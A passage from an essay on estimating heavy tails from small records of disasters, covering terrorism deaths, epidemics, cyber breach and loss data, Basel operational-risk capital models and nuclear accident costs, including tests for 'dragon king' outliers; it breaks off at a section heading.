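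Gentry White (2013), in one of the discussions, cites research showing that attacks tend to trigger further attacks. He also uses the assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the danger of forecasting from history. Someone relying on the record in 1864 would have predicted no assassinations in the next 40 years, because there had been none, but assassins killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. Someone doing the same in 1902 would have predicted five in the twentieth century, and there was one.

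Several discussants thought Clauset and Woodard's threshold was too low, and some proposed more flexible tail models such as the generalized Pareto. Cui and colleagues found in simulations that some of the intervals were too narrow. They thought the main advantage of statistical modelling here was explicit assumptions rather than precise estimates.

In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) argued that changing the threshold also changes the number of events in the sample, and that there is no clear method for comparing models fitted to samples of different sizes. A flexible model can overfit the few events left above a high threshold, and a simple power law gives some protection against this.

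Clauset and Woodard also gave the power law some priority because it was the only tail model with published mechanisms for the frequency of large attacks. In one, longer planning makes an attack exponentially deadlier but also gives the authorities more time to discover it. Exponential growth that stops at random does produce a power law, but they acknowledge that researchers still disagree about which mechanism is correct, if any. Nobody had published a comparable mechanism for the lognormal, but that reflects what researchers had studied more than how terrorism works.

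### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack this deadly in the decade from 2012 to 2021. The annual number of deadly attacks in their data had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan, so they considered three possible future rates. They assumed that the share of attacks killing at least 10 people, which had stayed close to 8%, would not change.

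| Deadly attacks per year | Lognormal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (optimistic) | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 (status quo) | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 (pessimistic) | 64% | 82% | 94% |

The forecast depends more on the number of attacks than on the tail model. Under the lognormal model, moving from the optimistic to the pessimistic attack rate raises the probability from 4% to 64%, while changing the model at the status quo rate raises it from 19% to 46%.

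No single attack in that decade killed as many people as the one on New York. The deadliest was probably the Islamic State group's massacre of recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014, which killed well over 1,000. But whether the forecast event occurred depends on what counts as one attack. In August 2014, the same group attacked the Yazidis around Sinjar. Several thousand people died by most estimates, but the killings took place over many days and in many villages.

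If the event did not occur, its absence is only weak evidence about which model is correct. At the status quo rate, the probability of a decade without such an attack was 81% under the lognormal, 69% under the stretched exponential and 54% under the power law. Someone who thought the three models equally likely in 2012 should have revised their probabilities to about 40%, 34% and 26%. If nothing else changed, it would take roughly 75 years without such an attack for the evidence to favour the lognormal over the power law by 20 to 1.

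### The dispute over epidemics

Records of epidemics are much smaller. Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, going back to the plague of Athens in 429 BC. In 2020 they concluded that the tail was so heavy that the mean would be infinite if deaths had no upper limit. Álvaro Corral re-analysed their data the following year. He found that a power law was compatible with the largest epidemics, but that the evidence was not conclusive and a lognormal could explain the data equally well. When he simulated records from a lognormal, their statistics were indistinguishable from those of the real record.

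Corral's objection to the firm power-law claim is convincing, because the claim rests on 72 events and Clauset and colleagues could not reliably rule out an exponential even with 100. The objection does not show that epidemics are mild, however. Recorded death tolls run from 1,000 to tens of millions, so any lognormal that fits them must be wide enough to make extreme events about as likely as many power laws do. How far the curve continues beyond the death toll of the Black Death, where the record has no data, remains in dispute.

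### Other pitfalls in small records

Rounded figures can make a good model fail a goodness-of-fit test. Clauset and Woodard repeated their study with the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007. Its death tolls include unusually many round numbers, such as 10, 20, 100 and 200, because people reporting attacks often estimate the toll. The power law failed the test, possibly because of this rounding rather than the true sizes of the attacks. The chosen threshold also changed to 39 deaths and the tail index to 1.9. The estimated chance of an attack as deadly as the one on New York was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

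Reporting cut-offs cause a different error. Most records miss some small events, and a threshold set where reporting is still incomplete makes the tail look too heavy. Suppose that losses above $1 million follow a power law with an index of 1.5, but the record misses half of those between $1 million and $3 million. Hill's formula would give an index of about 1.2, and the analyst would expect about 11 times as many losses above $10 billion as the true distribution implies. Raising the threshold to $3 million would remove the error but discard most of the data.

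A record can also mix populations with different tails. Attacks before 1998 in Clauset and Woodard's main database were mainly international, meaning that the attackers and their targets came from different countries, and had a tail index of 0.92. Later records included domestic attacks, and the tail index for the whole database was 1.4. In a mixed record, the population with the heaviest tail eventually accounts for nearly all the largest events, even if it contributes few of the ordinary ones. Analysing the attacks separately by type of weapon raised the estimated chance of an attack as deadly as the one on New York from 35% to 56%.

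Dividing the data leaves fewer events in each group, which makes the threshold matter more. Attacks in economically developed countries made up 5.3% of the database. For these attacks, the estimated chance was 3% when the procedure chose the threshold and 23% when the threshold was fixed at 10 deaths. The 3% estimate is not far from the 1% level at which Clauset and Woodard would have called the attack unlikely.

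Failing to reject a power law does not confirm it, though people often read the result that way. Even when the p-value is 0.40, many wrong models would also pass the test in a small sample. Rejecting a power law also doesn't show that the tail is thin. The procedure ruled out the plain power law for earthquakes and the wealth of the richest Americans, and both are still very unequally distributed.

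### When the choice of model changes a decision

Clauset and colleagues point out that a decision-maker may only need to know that a distribution has a heavy tail. Engineers planning network capacity, for example, may only need to measure how heavy the tail of file sizes is. The tail's exact shape matters when extrapolating far beyond the data.

The terrorism study can illustrate both cases. The table below compares the power law with an index of 1.4 with the matching lognormal described above. The averages cover attacks that kill at least 10 people, and the last row assumes 994 such attacks in 40 years.

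| Quantity | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per attack | 35 | 32 |
| Average, counting at most 2,749 deaths per attack | 32 | 31 |
| Average number of deaths beyond the first 2,749 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of an attack killing 100,000 or more in 40 years | 1 in 400 | 1 in 22,000 |

The choice between the power law and the lognormal would barely matter to an insurer that paid a fixed sum per death and stopped at 2,749 deaths, because its expected costs would differ by only about 3%. A government that covered everything above this limit would expect to pay more than eight times as much under the power law as under the lognormal. The choice matters even more for a programme that would be worthwhile only if an attack killing 100,000 people had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in 40 years, because only the power law gives a probability that high.

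More careful fitting of the same 994 attacks would not settle that last decision. An attack that killed 100,000 people would probably require a biological or nuclear weapon, and nearly all the attacks in the record involved explosives, guns, fire or knives. Clauset and Woodard estimated only a 2% chance that any chemical or biological attack between 1968 and 2007 would have killed as many people as the attack on New York. Their estimate is low because such attacks have been rare at every size. Evidence about who could obtain these weapons would therefore be more useful than another test of the curve.

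## Loss records from cyber incidents and bank operations

Companies lose money to hackers, faulty software and dishonest staff far more often than terrorists kill ten people, so the loss datasets are larger than those for attacks or wars. Analysts can also multiply and divide the severity figures, which are amounts of money or numbers of stolen records. Cyber incidents resemble AI incidents more than floods or epidemics do, because the harm spreads through software and its causes change from year to year.

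### Breaches measured in stolen records

Early work counted stolen identities rather than money. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 losses of personal data, such as credit card and social security numbers, mostly in the United States between 2000 and November 2008. The largest, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million identities. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes followed a power law with a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, and the extra parameter of a stretched exponential did not significantly improve the fit.

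The record held fewer events below 70,000 identities than the power law predicts, which Maillart and Sornette attribute to missing reports. Thefts from home computers hardly appeared in the database, although an estimate from the time put the number of infected computers worldwide at 100 to 150 million.

The number of events rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of their sizes stayed the same throughout. With an index below 1, total losses grow faster than the number of events, because a longer record is more likely to include an enormous loss. At an index of 0.7, doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7 even if events are no more frequent, so a steady risk can appear to be getting worse.

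Maillart and Sornette also proposed that the heavy tail comes from the way organisations concentrate data. The sizes of organisations follow a power law with an index of about 1, and the largest thefts grew as the number of employees to the power of 1.3. If a thief who breaks in is about as likely to take a lot as a little, these two facts imply an index of 1/1.3, or 0.77, for the thefts, which is within the margin of error of the measured value. The link between employees and theft size was estimated from only 269 universities and 105 listed companies, but it suggests that studying who holds the data could reveal as much about the worst case as studying past thefts.

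Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed a public database of US breaches covering about a decade from 2005. They found that breach sizes followed a lognormal distribution and that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent. They attributed the alarming headlines to the heavy tail, which produces record-breaking events even when nothing has changed. They put the chance of a US breach of 10 million records or more in the following year at only 31%.

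Some of the largest breaches of that decade were missing from the data. In September 2016 Yahoo disclosed that hackers had stolen data on at least 500 million accounts in 2014. In December it disclosed a 2013 theft of data on more than 1 billion accounts, and in October 2017 it raised that figure to 3 billion. A trend estimated from recent years can easily miss breaches that are disclosed this late.

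Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, found that half of the breaches entered into one database in late 2012 had happened more than 49 days earlier, and a tenth more than 570 days earlier. Their own data covered 1,713 US breaches of at least 10,000 records between 2005 and September 2017. The overall frequency of breaches above 50,000 records showed no trend, which agrees with Edwards and colleagues. But Wheatley and colleagues found that hacks by outsiders were getting worse, while lost devices, accidental disclosures and thefts by insiders were roughly stable.

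Hacks of more than 10,000 records became 8% more frequent each year, and hacks of more than 1 million records became 19% more frequent. The tail index for hacks fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. For a hack of at least 10,000 records, an index of 0.65 gives a 1 in 400 chance of reaching 100 million records, while an index of 0.35 gives a 1 in 25 chance. Large web companies suffered only about 4% of the breaches but accounted for about 79% of the breached records that Wheatley and colleagues could assign to a sector. This fits the idea that the tail depends on how concentrated data is.

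The shape of the curve remained uncertain even for hacks. For the 167 hacks since 2014 that exceeded 25,000 records, a lognormal fitted as well as a power law with an upper limit. A power law without a limit fitted significantly worse, as expected, because nobody can steal more records than the largest database holds. But that limit is hard to estimate from past thefts. The maximum estimated from breaches up to 2015 was about 200 million records, growing by half over five years, and the Yahoo theft was 15 times larger.

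Wheatley and colleagues also published a forecast, which few tail studies do. For US hacks in the second half of 2018, they predicted a median total of 0.5 billion stolen records, with a 10% chance of more than 5.4 billion and a 5% chance of more than 7.8 billion. By May 2019, the reported total for that period was 4.5 billion. This was nine times the median and nearly at the 90th percentile, with late reports still to come, though they describe it as close to the median. The outcome is compatible with their model, but it also shows that the median is a poor guide to the total in such a process. Even the model's average, 1.6 billion, was three times the median.

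### Breaches measured in money

Advisen, a company that supplies data to insurers, collects records of cyber incidents from news reports, court cases and regulators. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) examined 132,126 of these incidents from 2008 to 2020. Only 4,667 of them, or 3.5%, had a known financial loss. Of these losses, 85% were below $2 million, 5% exceeded $10 million, 1.4% exceeded $100 million and 0.17%, or about eight losses, exceeded $1 billion. The largest 0.5% of losses added up to about as much as all the others combined.

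The reported median loss is $108,000, the 90th percentile is $6.4 million and the mean is $16.8 million, so the mean is larger than nine losses in ten. These figures appear to describe a lognormal curve fitted to the losses, because a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 3.18 reproduces all three. The plain average of the 4,667 losses, calculated from the totals for each type of incident, is about $10.8 million. The lognormal's mean is higher because the curve includes larger losses, or more of them, than the record contains.

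Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, drew a much bleaker conclusion from the same database. They kept the 3,792 losses for which they knew the company's revenue and number of employees, and applied Hill's estimator at many thresholds to each type of incident and each business sector. Most of the estimated tail indices were below 0.5, well inside the range where the mean is infinite. But when they fitted whole distributions to the pooled losses, the lognormal, which has a finite mean, fit better than the generalized Pareto, although a goodness-of-fit test rejected both. For data thefts by hackers, the second-largest category, the test rejected the generalized Pareto but not the lognormal.

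Dacorogna and colleagues studied cybercrime complaints made from July 2015 to April 2019 to the French Gendarmerie Nationale, which polices rural and suburban areas. Of 208,037 complaints, 60,985 stated a financial loss, and most of the losses above €500 came from fraud. Above a threshold of about €10,000, the tail index was estimated at 1.24, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance. Hill's estimator at the same threshold gave 1.04, with an interval that included values low enough to make the mean infinite.

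The researchers read the 1,100 largest complaints by hand. Most of the errors they found were missing decimal points, which turned amounts like €500.00 into €50,000. Such a mistake moves an ordinary loss into the tail, where a few events determine the estimate. Few other records receive this kind of check.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Data | Finding about the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Stolen identities, 2000–2008 | Tail index 0.7 |
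| Edwards and colleagues | Breached records, US, about a decade from 2005 | Lognormal, no upward trend |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Breached records, US, 2005–2017 | Hacks: index falling to 0.3–0.4, lognormal also fits |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | Dollars, mostly US companies, 2008–2020 | Lognormal with a mean of $16.8 million |
| Malavasi and colleagues | Dollars, mostly US companies, 2008–2020 | Index mostly below 0.5 |
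| Dacorogna and colleagues | Euros, mostly individuals in France, 2015–2019 | Index 1.24 |

Differences in threshold explain much of the disagreement over the Advisen losses. The lognormal distribution that matches Shevchenko and colleagues' figures has a finite mean, but someone who applied Hill's estimator, which uses only losses above a chosen threshold, to losses drawn from it could easily conclude that the mean is infinite.

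| Threshold | Losses above it, out of 4,667 | Tail index that Hill's estimator tends to give |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million (median) | 2,334 | 0.39 |
| $6.4 million (90th percentile) | 467 | 0.66 |
| $180 million (99th percentile) | 47 | 0.93 |
| $2 billion (99.9th percentile) | 5 | 1.14 |

The estimated tail index passes 1, the level above which the mean is finite, only when fewer than 50 losses remain above the threshold. If an analyst spreads thresholds evenly over the whole record, about half of the estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.5, close to the values that Malavasi and colleagues report. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence of an infinite mean. An index below 0.5 also predicts too many giant losses. Even at 0.5, if 5% of losses exceed $10 million, about 23 of the 4,667 should exceed $1 billion, three times the actual number.

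The choice of distribution still matters for the largest losses. About 1 loss in 130,000 exceeds $100 billion under the lognormal, compared with about 1 in 5,900 under a power law with an index of 0.66 that starts at the 90th percentile. Insurance calculations are even more sensitive. Malavasi and colleagues calculated how much wealth an insurer would need to cover a company worth $1 billion against data theft by hackers, with each payment capped at $100 million. The insurer would need more than 400 million times the company's wealth, far more money than exists. They attribute this to a tail index below 1, and the estimate of that index depends on the threshold.

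The tail index also depends on whether breaches are measured in records or dollars, because the cost of a breach grows more slowly than the number of records. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate in which cost rises with the number of records to the power of 0.76, and another, which includes larger breaches, in which the power is 0.3. Dividing the tail index for records by this power gives the index for dollars. A record index of 0.35 becomes 0.46 under the first estimate, which implies an infinite mean cost, and 1.17 under the second, which implies a finite one. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relation between records and losses, so any conversion is doubtful for a particular breach. Counting records also leaves out incidents in which nobody steals data.

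The sources also cover different populations. The French complaints come mostly from individuals, who have less to lose than a multinational, and the Advisen losses come from organisations whose incidents became public. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a survey of estimates from many fields, reports indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses drawn from databases of operational losses. One such database excludes losses under $100,000. None of these sources is a random sample of cyber incidents, and the loss is unknown for 96.5% of the incidents that Advisen lists.

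The period studied matters because the mix of incidents changes over time. Lost and stolen devices were a large part of the Advisen record between 2008 and 2011 but a small part later, while extortion and phishing grew. A constant tail index for all breaches can hide a falling index for hacks if milder causes make up enough of the total. The studies agree that cyber losses are heavy-tailed but disagree on whether the mean is finite, and the data include too few losses and are too poor in quality to settle the question.

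### Losses that hit many companies at once

Most of these records list losses company by company. The worst cyber events so far were large because one cause affected many companies.

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through an update to accounting software used widely in Ukraine. It spread by itself through corporate networks and destroyed data on the computers it reached, including those of multinationals with offices in Ukraine. Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, reported a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. Six large victims, including the drug maker Merck ($870 million), the delivery company FedEx ($400 million) and the shipping company Maersk ($300 million), accounted for about $2.3 billion of that.

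The Advisen data hardly capture an event like NotPetya. Their category for disruptions too widespread to assign to individual organisations contains only one known loss in thirteen years, of $390,000. The category for disrupted networks and websites, which covers malware, has 181 known losses that add up to about $3.4 billion, a third of the estimate for NotPetya. Even a perfect fit to the tail of the company losses would give no estimate of the chance of another NotPetya.

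On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash when they started. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million devices had already been disabled, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the loss. Since there was no attacker and nobody stole any data, the outage would count as zero in a study of stolen records.

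Large losses can spread through supply chains as well as through software. In October 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber events, estimated that the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had cost the United Kingdom £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers that had not been hacked themselves. The International Monetary Fund estimated in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 that the size of extreme cyber losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion.

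All these figures are far below the losses in the scenarios that worry insurers. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a major attack on a payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The estimate comes from a model of how such an attack would spread through the economy, since no record contains a similar attack.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) states that testing whether the total losses from cyber catastrophes follow a power law would take many more catastrophes than anyone has recorded. The paper therefore tries to connect them to a larger number of smaller events, which it calls "kittens", on the assumption that an event's total loss is correlated with its number of victims. It cites the Marriott and Capital One breaches as two of the largest known losses to single companies. These probably used up insurance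 cover of $350 million and $400 million, so a loss of $10 billion would almost certainly involve many victims.

Small outages caused by faulty updates can plausibly help predict large ones. A faulty update from a small supplier and one from CrowdStrike fail in the same way and differ mainly in how many customers the supplier has, so market shares indicate how large the next outage could be. It is much less plausible that records of ordinary cybercrime help predict the damage from malware that a state releases during a war, because those attacks arise from a separate process.

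### Setting bank capital from loss records

Bank regulators relied on estimates of this kind for more than a decade. Banks call losses from fraud, lawsuits, errors, failed systems and external events operational losses, and most of the early cyber data came from databases of these losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, first required banks to hold capital against operational losses under the Basel II agreement of 2004. Under its Advanced Measurement Approach, a bank could calculate the amount with its own model if its supervisor approved.

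The capital had to cover a year's operational losses with 99.9% probability, so losses should exceed it in only one year in 1,000. Banks needed at least five years of their own loss data, or three when they first adopted the approach. Malavasi and colleagues note that banks also had to use loss data from other banks, scenarios drawn up by experts, and information about their business and internal controls. Most banks modelled the frequency and severity of losses separately, simulated many possible years, and set the capital at the total loss that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeded.

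Suppose a bank has 100 losses above €10,000 every year, their sizes follow a power law, and the bank must hold enough capital to cover its losses in 999 years out of 1,000. One loss usually accounts for most of the total in a disastrous year, so the capital must be about as large as the loss that only 1 in 100,000 losses exceeds. Five years of data contain 500 losses, so the model has to estimate the size of a loss about 200 times rarer than the largest one in its record.

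| Tail index | Approximate largest loss in five years | Capital needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | €1.8 million | €150 million |
| 1.0 | €5 million | €1 billion |
| 0.7 | €72 million | €139 billion |

These are realistic values for the index. Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analysed more than 47,000 operational losses that the Basel Committee had collected from 89 banks. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, he found tail indices between 0.7 and 1.2 for the eight business lines into which the Committee divides banking. Six were below 1, two of them significantly. Only the largest banks have as much capital as the bottom row of the table would require.

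Random error alone would make the capital estimate unreliable. If the true index is 1, an estimate from 500 losses has a 95% interval of roughly 0.91 to 1.09, which puts the capital anywhere between €0.4 billion and €3 billion. This assumes the bank can treat all its losses as one sample, but Basel II distinguished eight business lines and seven types of event, and a bank that modelled all 56 combinations separately would have about nine losses for each.

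Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, examined how such heavy tails affect capital calculations. Banks normally expect two independent businesses to need less capital together than separately, because both are unlikely to have a disastrous year at the same time. With an index of 1.5, two identical businesses together need about 1.6 times as much capital as one. With an index of 0.7, they need about 2.7 times as much, so adding up the separate amounts gives too little. Spreading the risk then makes the position worse, because each additional business adds another chance of a loss that exceeds all the others.

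Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges and Pitfalls in Measuring Operational Risk from Loss Data*, identified extrapolation to the 99.9% level as a central difficulty of the approach. Models that fit the available losses acceptably could produce very different amounts of capital. Dutta and Perry (2006) had already found this in *A Tale of Tails* when they applied several standard distributions to the losses of individual US banks.

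A supervisor also could not find out from experience whether a bank's figure was right. If capital covers losses in 999 years out of 1,000, the chance of five years without a breach is 99.5%. If it covers them in only 99 years out of 100, the chance is still 95%. Pooling data from many banks helps a little, but only if their losses are independent. A group of 100 banks with correct figures would average about one breach in ten years.

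The financial crisis of 2007–2009 showed that large losses at different banks can share a cause. Many banks had sold mortgages and mortgage securities with the same defects, and the lawsuits and fines reached them within a few years of each other. In August 2014, Bank of America alone agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle claims by the US government. Loss records from the early 2000s contained nothing like this, because the practices behind it had only just begun or had not yet led to lawsuits.

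### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the approach

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing banks' own models for operational risk, and it confirmed the decision in December 2017. It said the models were complex and hard to compare between banks, and that the wide range of modelling practices had reduced confidence in capital ratios. It also said that capital had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that losses from misconduct and inadequate controls had shown how hard it was to estimate capital requirements with internal models.

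This is strong evidence against using a few years of losses to set a precise amount for a one-in-1,000-year event. Conditions were better than in most fields, with trained modellers, defined categories, losses in a common currency and supervisors who could inspect the data. Even so, supervisors could not get figures they could trust or compare.

The episode is weaker evidence about loss records in general. Banks had a financial reason to prefer models that gave low capital, so some of the variation came from incentives. The models also mixed recorded losses with scenarios and judgement, so we can't tell how well the records would have done alone. Nor does the episode suggest that the losses were useless for events that happen every few years. With the 500 losses above and an index between 0.91 and 1.09, the estimate of the loss that the bank should expect to exceed about once a year is between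 €0.7 million and €1.6 million. This range is far narrower than the one for the 99.9% level.

The replacement uses past losses much more cautiously. It calculates a base requirement from the bank's income and activity, then applies a multiplier that depends on the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. The multiplier is 1 when 15 times this average equals the base requirement. It rises only to about 2.1 if losses are ten times that level, and falls to about 0.54 if the bank has had no losses. A single huge loss can therefore raise a bank's requirement without dominating it, and the formula does not estimate the probability of the next one. National authorities may also fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank. The European Union did so, so past losses no longer affect the minimum capital an EU bank must hold against operational risk.

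## Records of industrial accidents

Serious industrial accidents are rarer than data breaches or bank losses, whose databases hold thousands of events, so a study of the worst accidents may rest on a few dozen. But industry produces evidence that those databases lack. Engineers calculate in advance how often to expect a disaster, and researchers can compare their estimates with the accident record. Employers also count minor injuries in large numbers, and many safety managers have taken a falling count as a sign that deaths will fall too.

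### The cost of nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 at nuclear plants and at the mines, factories and transport links that serve them. They included any accident that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They calculated the cost of each accident by adding property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and legal costs, plus $6 million per death. The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 cost about $166 billion, nearly 60% of the total for all 174.

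By ordinary measures, the nuclear industry became safer. The yearly number of accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s relative to the number of reactors, dropped again after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and then settled at about one a year worldwide. The median cost of these accidents was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. Accidents since 1980 follow a power law with a tail index of about 0.55, and the estimate stays between 0.5 and 0.6 for any threshold from $20 million to $1 billion. Wheatley and colleagues date the change to shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They suggest that better safety practice may suppress small accidents but lead to occasional larger ones.

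That explanation is plausible but not established. As they point out, the industry probably also reported more small accidents after 1979, which would lower the median even if no plant became safer. Three years earlier, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, had found no significant change in the tail. They divided 99 accidents into three periods, split at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but the mix of small and large ones stayed the same, with a tail index of about 0.7. The later dataset is larger, but it has only 44 accidents above $20 million before 1980 and 59 after.

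The forecasts are even less secure. Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, using the highest accident rate they consider plausible and an extra-heavy tail for accidents above $1.1 billion. With their lowest rate and the plain power law, the same calculation lengthens that period to about 130 years.

When the tail index is below 1, as it is here, the average cost depends on the worst possible accident. Wheatley and colleagues calculate an average of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the worst case is ten times as costly. They see no sign of an upper limit in the data, and mention that New York and Zurich are each close to a nuclear plant.

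### Accidents measured in deaths

The Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, has kept a database of severe accidents in the energy sector since the 1990s. An accident counts as severe if it kills at least five people or meets one of several other criteria, such as 200 people evacuated. The institute then compares energy sources by deaths per unit of electricity.

Death tolls from coal and hydropower accidents have very different tails. China's coal industry had about 800 severe accidents between 1994 and 1999, which killed about 11,000 people, or roughly 14 each. The failure of China's Banqiao and Shimantan dams in August 1975 killed about 26,000 people, more than all of those coal accidents together. A ranking based only on years without a dam failure would have wrongly shown hydropower to be the safer industry.

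Nuclear power's place in the comparison depends on which deaths are counted. Chernobyl killed 31 people in the short term, but the institute estimates that its radiation will cause 9,000 to 33,000 more deaths over 70 years. Fukushima, the costliest accident in Wheatley and colleagues' data, killed almost nobody directly through radiation. Western reactors have had too few deadly accidents for a statistical estimate, so the institute uses engineering models instead.

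### Comparing engineers' estimates with the record

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents with models called probabilistic safety assessments. They list the faults that could start an accident, trace the sequences that could follow, and combine the failure probabilities of equipment and operators along each sequence. Light-water reactors are the most common type, and for most of them the estimated chance of core damage is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. The estimated chance of a large early release of radiation is about a tenth of that.

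Sornette and colleagues compared these figures with the 10,000 to 15,000 years of operation that the world's reactors had accumulated. Over that period, even the most pessimistic estimate implies only about one expected case of core damage and 0.1 expected large releases. There had actually been three to five cases of core damage, depending on how one counts the three reactors at Fukushima, and two to four large releases.

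Chernobyl was not a light-water reactor, which leaves Fukushima as the only release to explain. At an estimated rate of one release per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was 10% to 14%. The releases look like the stronger evidence only if Chernobyl is included, because the chance of two or more was about 1%. Sornette and colleagues themselves regard the numbers as too small for broad conclusions.

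They therefore turned to the costs of all 99 accidents and found that accidents costing over $1 billion had been about 100 times as frequent as safety assessments implied. This comparison uses more data but is less exact, because the predicted curve dates from the 1970s and covers reactors, while the record also includes other nuclear facilities and the cost of lost production. They warn that the database is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations.

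According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists in safety assessment reply that the method is sound but that most applications cover only part of the risk. Many leave out triggers from outside the plant, such as floods, or model one reactor at a time. At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled several reactors together. The specialists thus concede that the published probabilities omit some of the ways the worst accidents happen.

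Sornette and colleagues also offer a simple model of how a small error in an assessment could become a large one. An accident passes from one level of severity to the next with probability β, and each level adds Λ times as much damage as the one before. If Λ is above 1, damage follows a power law with index |ln β| / ln Λ, by the same reasoning as for outbreaks that stop at a random time.

| | β, chance of continuing | Λ, growth per level | Implied tail index | Chance of passing 50 levels |
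|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assessments | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 1 in 190 |
| Accident record | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1 in 13 |

Changing each number by about 5% moves the tail from finite variance to infinite mean. The levels do not correspond to real safety barriers, so the model cannot show where the assessments went wrong.

### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that in some systems the largest accidents are even larger than the heavy-tailed curve that fits the rest would predict. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he named such events dragon kings, "king" because they dominate the total and "dragon" because they differ in kind from the other events. He attributes them to a mechanism, such as a runaway chain of failures, that takes over above a certain size.

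A test needs a null model, which describes how the data would look without dragon kings. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), a review, notes that many outlier tests assume a bell curve, so any heavy-tailed record appears to contain outliers. Tests for dragon kings use a power law as the null model instead.

One of them is the DK-test, from *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011). Like Hill's estimator, it uses the logarithms of the values. If the data follow a power law, the average gap between the largest and second-largest logarithms is twice the next gap and three times the one after. The analyst multiplies each gap by its rank to make the averages equal, then checks whether the top few are too wide compared with the others.

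Wheatley and colleagues applied this test to the three costliest accidents since 1980: Fukushima, Chernobyl and one at Tsuruga in Japan. The p-value was about 0.1 across a range of thresholds, which is suggestive at best. Fukushima's cost doesn't need a special explanation either. Their fit that ignores the sizes of the three largest accidents, with an index of 0.61, still gives about a one in four chance that one of 55 accidents would cost as much as Fukushima. They kept the plain power law as their main model of costs.

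Their evidence is better for radiation, which they measured on a scale where each step means ten times as much released. Of the 15 accidents above 3.5, 11 are below about 5 and four are between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. A model with a separate cluster for the largest accidents fitted better than a single exponential, with a p-value of 0.04.

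If there were no separate cluster, each accident above 5 would have about a 30% chance of exceeding 7, so the chance of all four doing so would be about 1 in 120. However, the researchers noticed the gap before they tested it, which makes it look more surprising than it is. The result also depends on only four accidents. Sornette and colleagues did not count one of them, Three Mile Island, among the large releases, because little radioactive iodine escaped. Leaving it out raises the chance to about 1 in 37.

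*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) draws a firmer conclusion from the same data, that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but acknowledges that the tests lose power among the top 20 events. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, asked how to tell a dragon king from the normal scatter expected in any random sample. They test whether the largest points deviate further from a power law than chance allows. Even Sornette and Ouillon (2012), who see clear evidence of dragon kings in many systems, call this "a very delicate and difficult field" in *Dragon-kings* because data are scarce.

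The case for a gap between contained and uncontained nuclear accidents remains unproven, and a test on 15 events could hardly have settled it. The stronger argument is physical. Once a core has melted and the containment has failed, little remains to stop the release, so an engineer would expect such a gap.

### Heinrich's triangle

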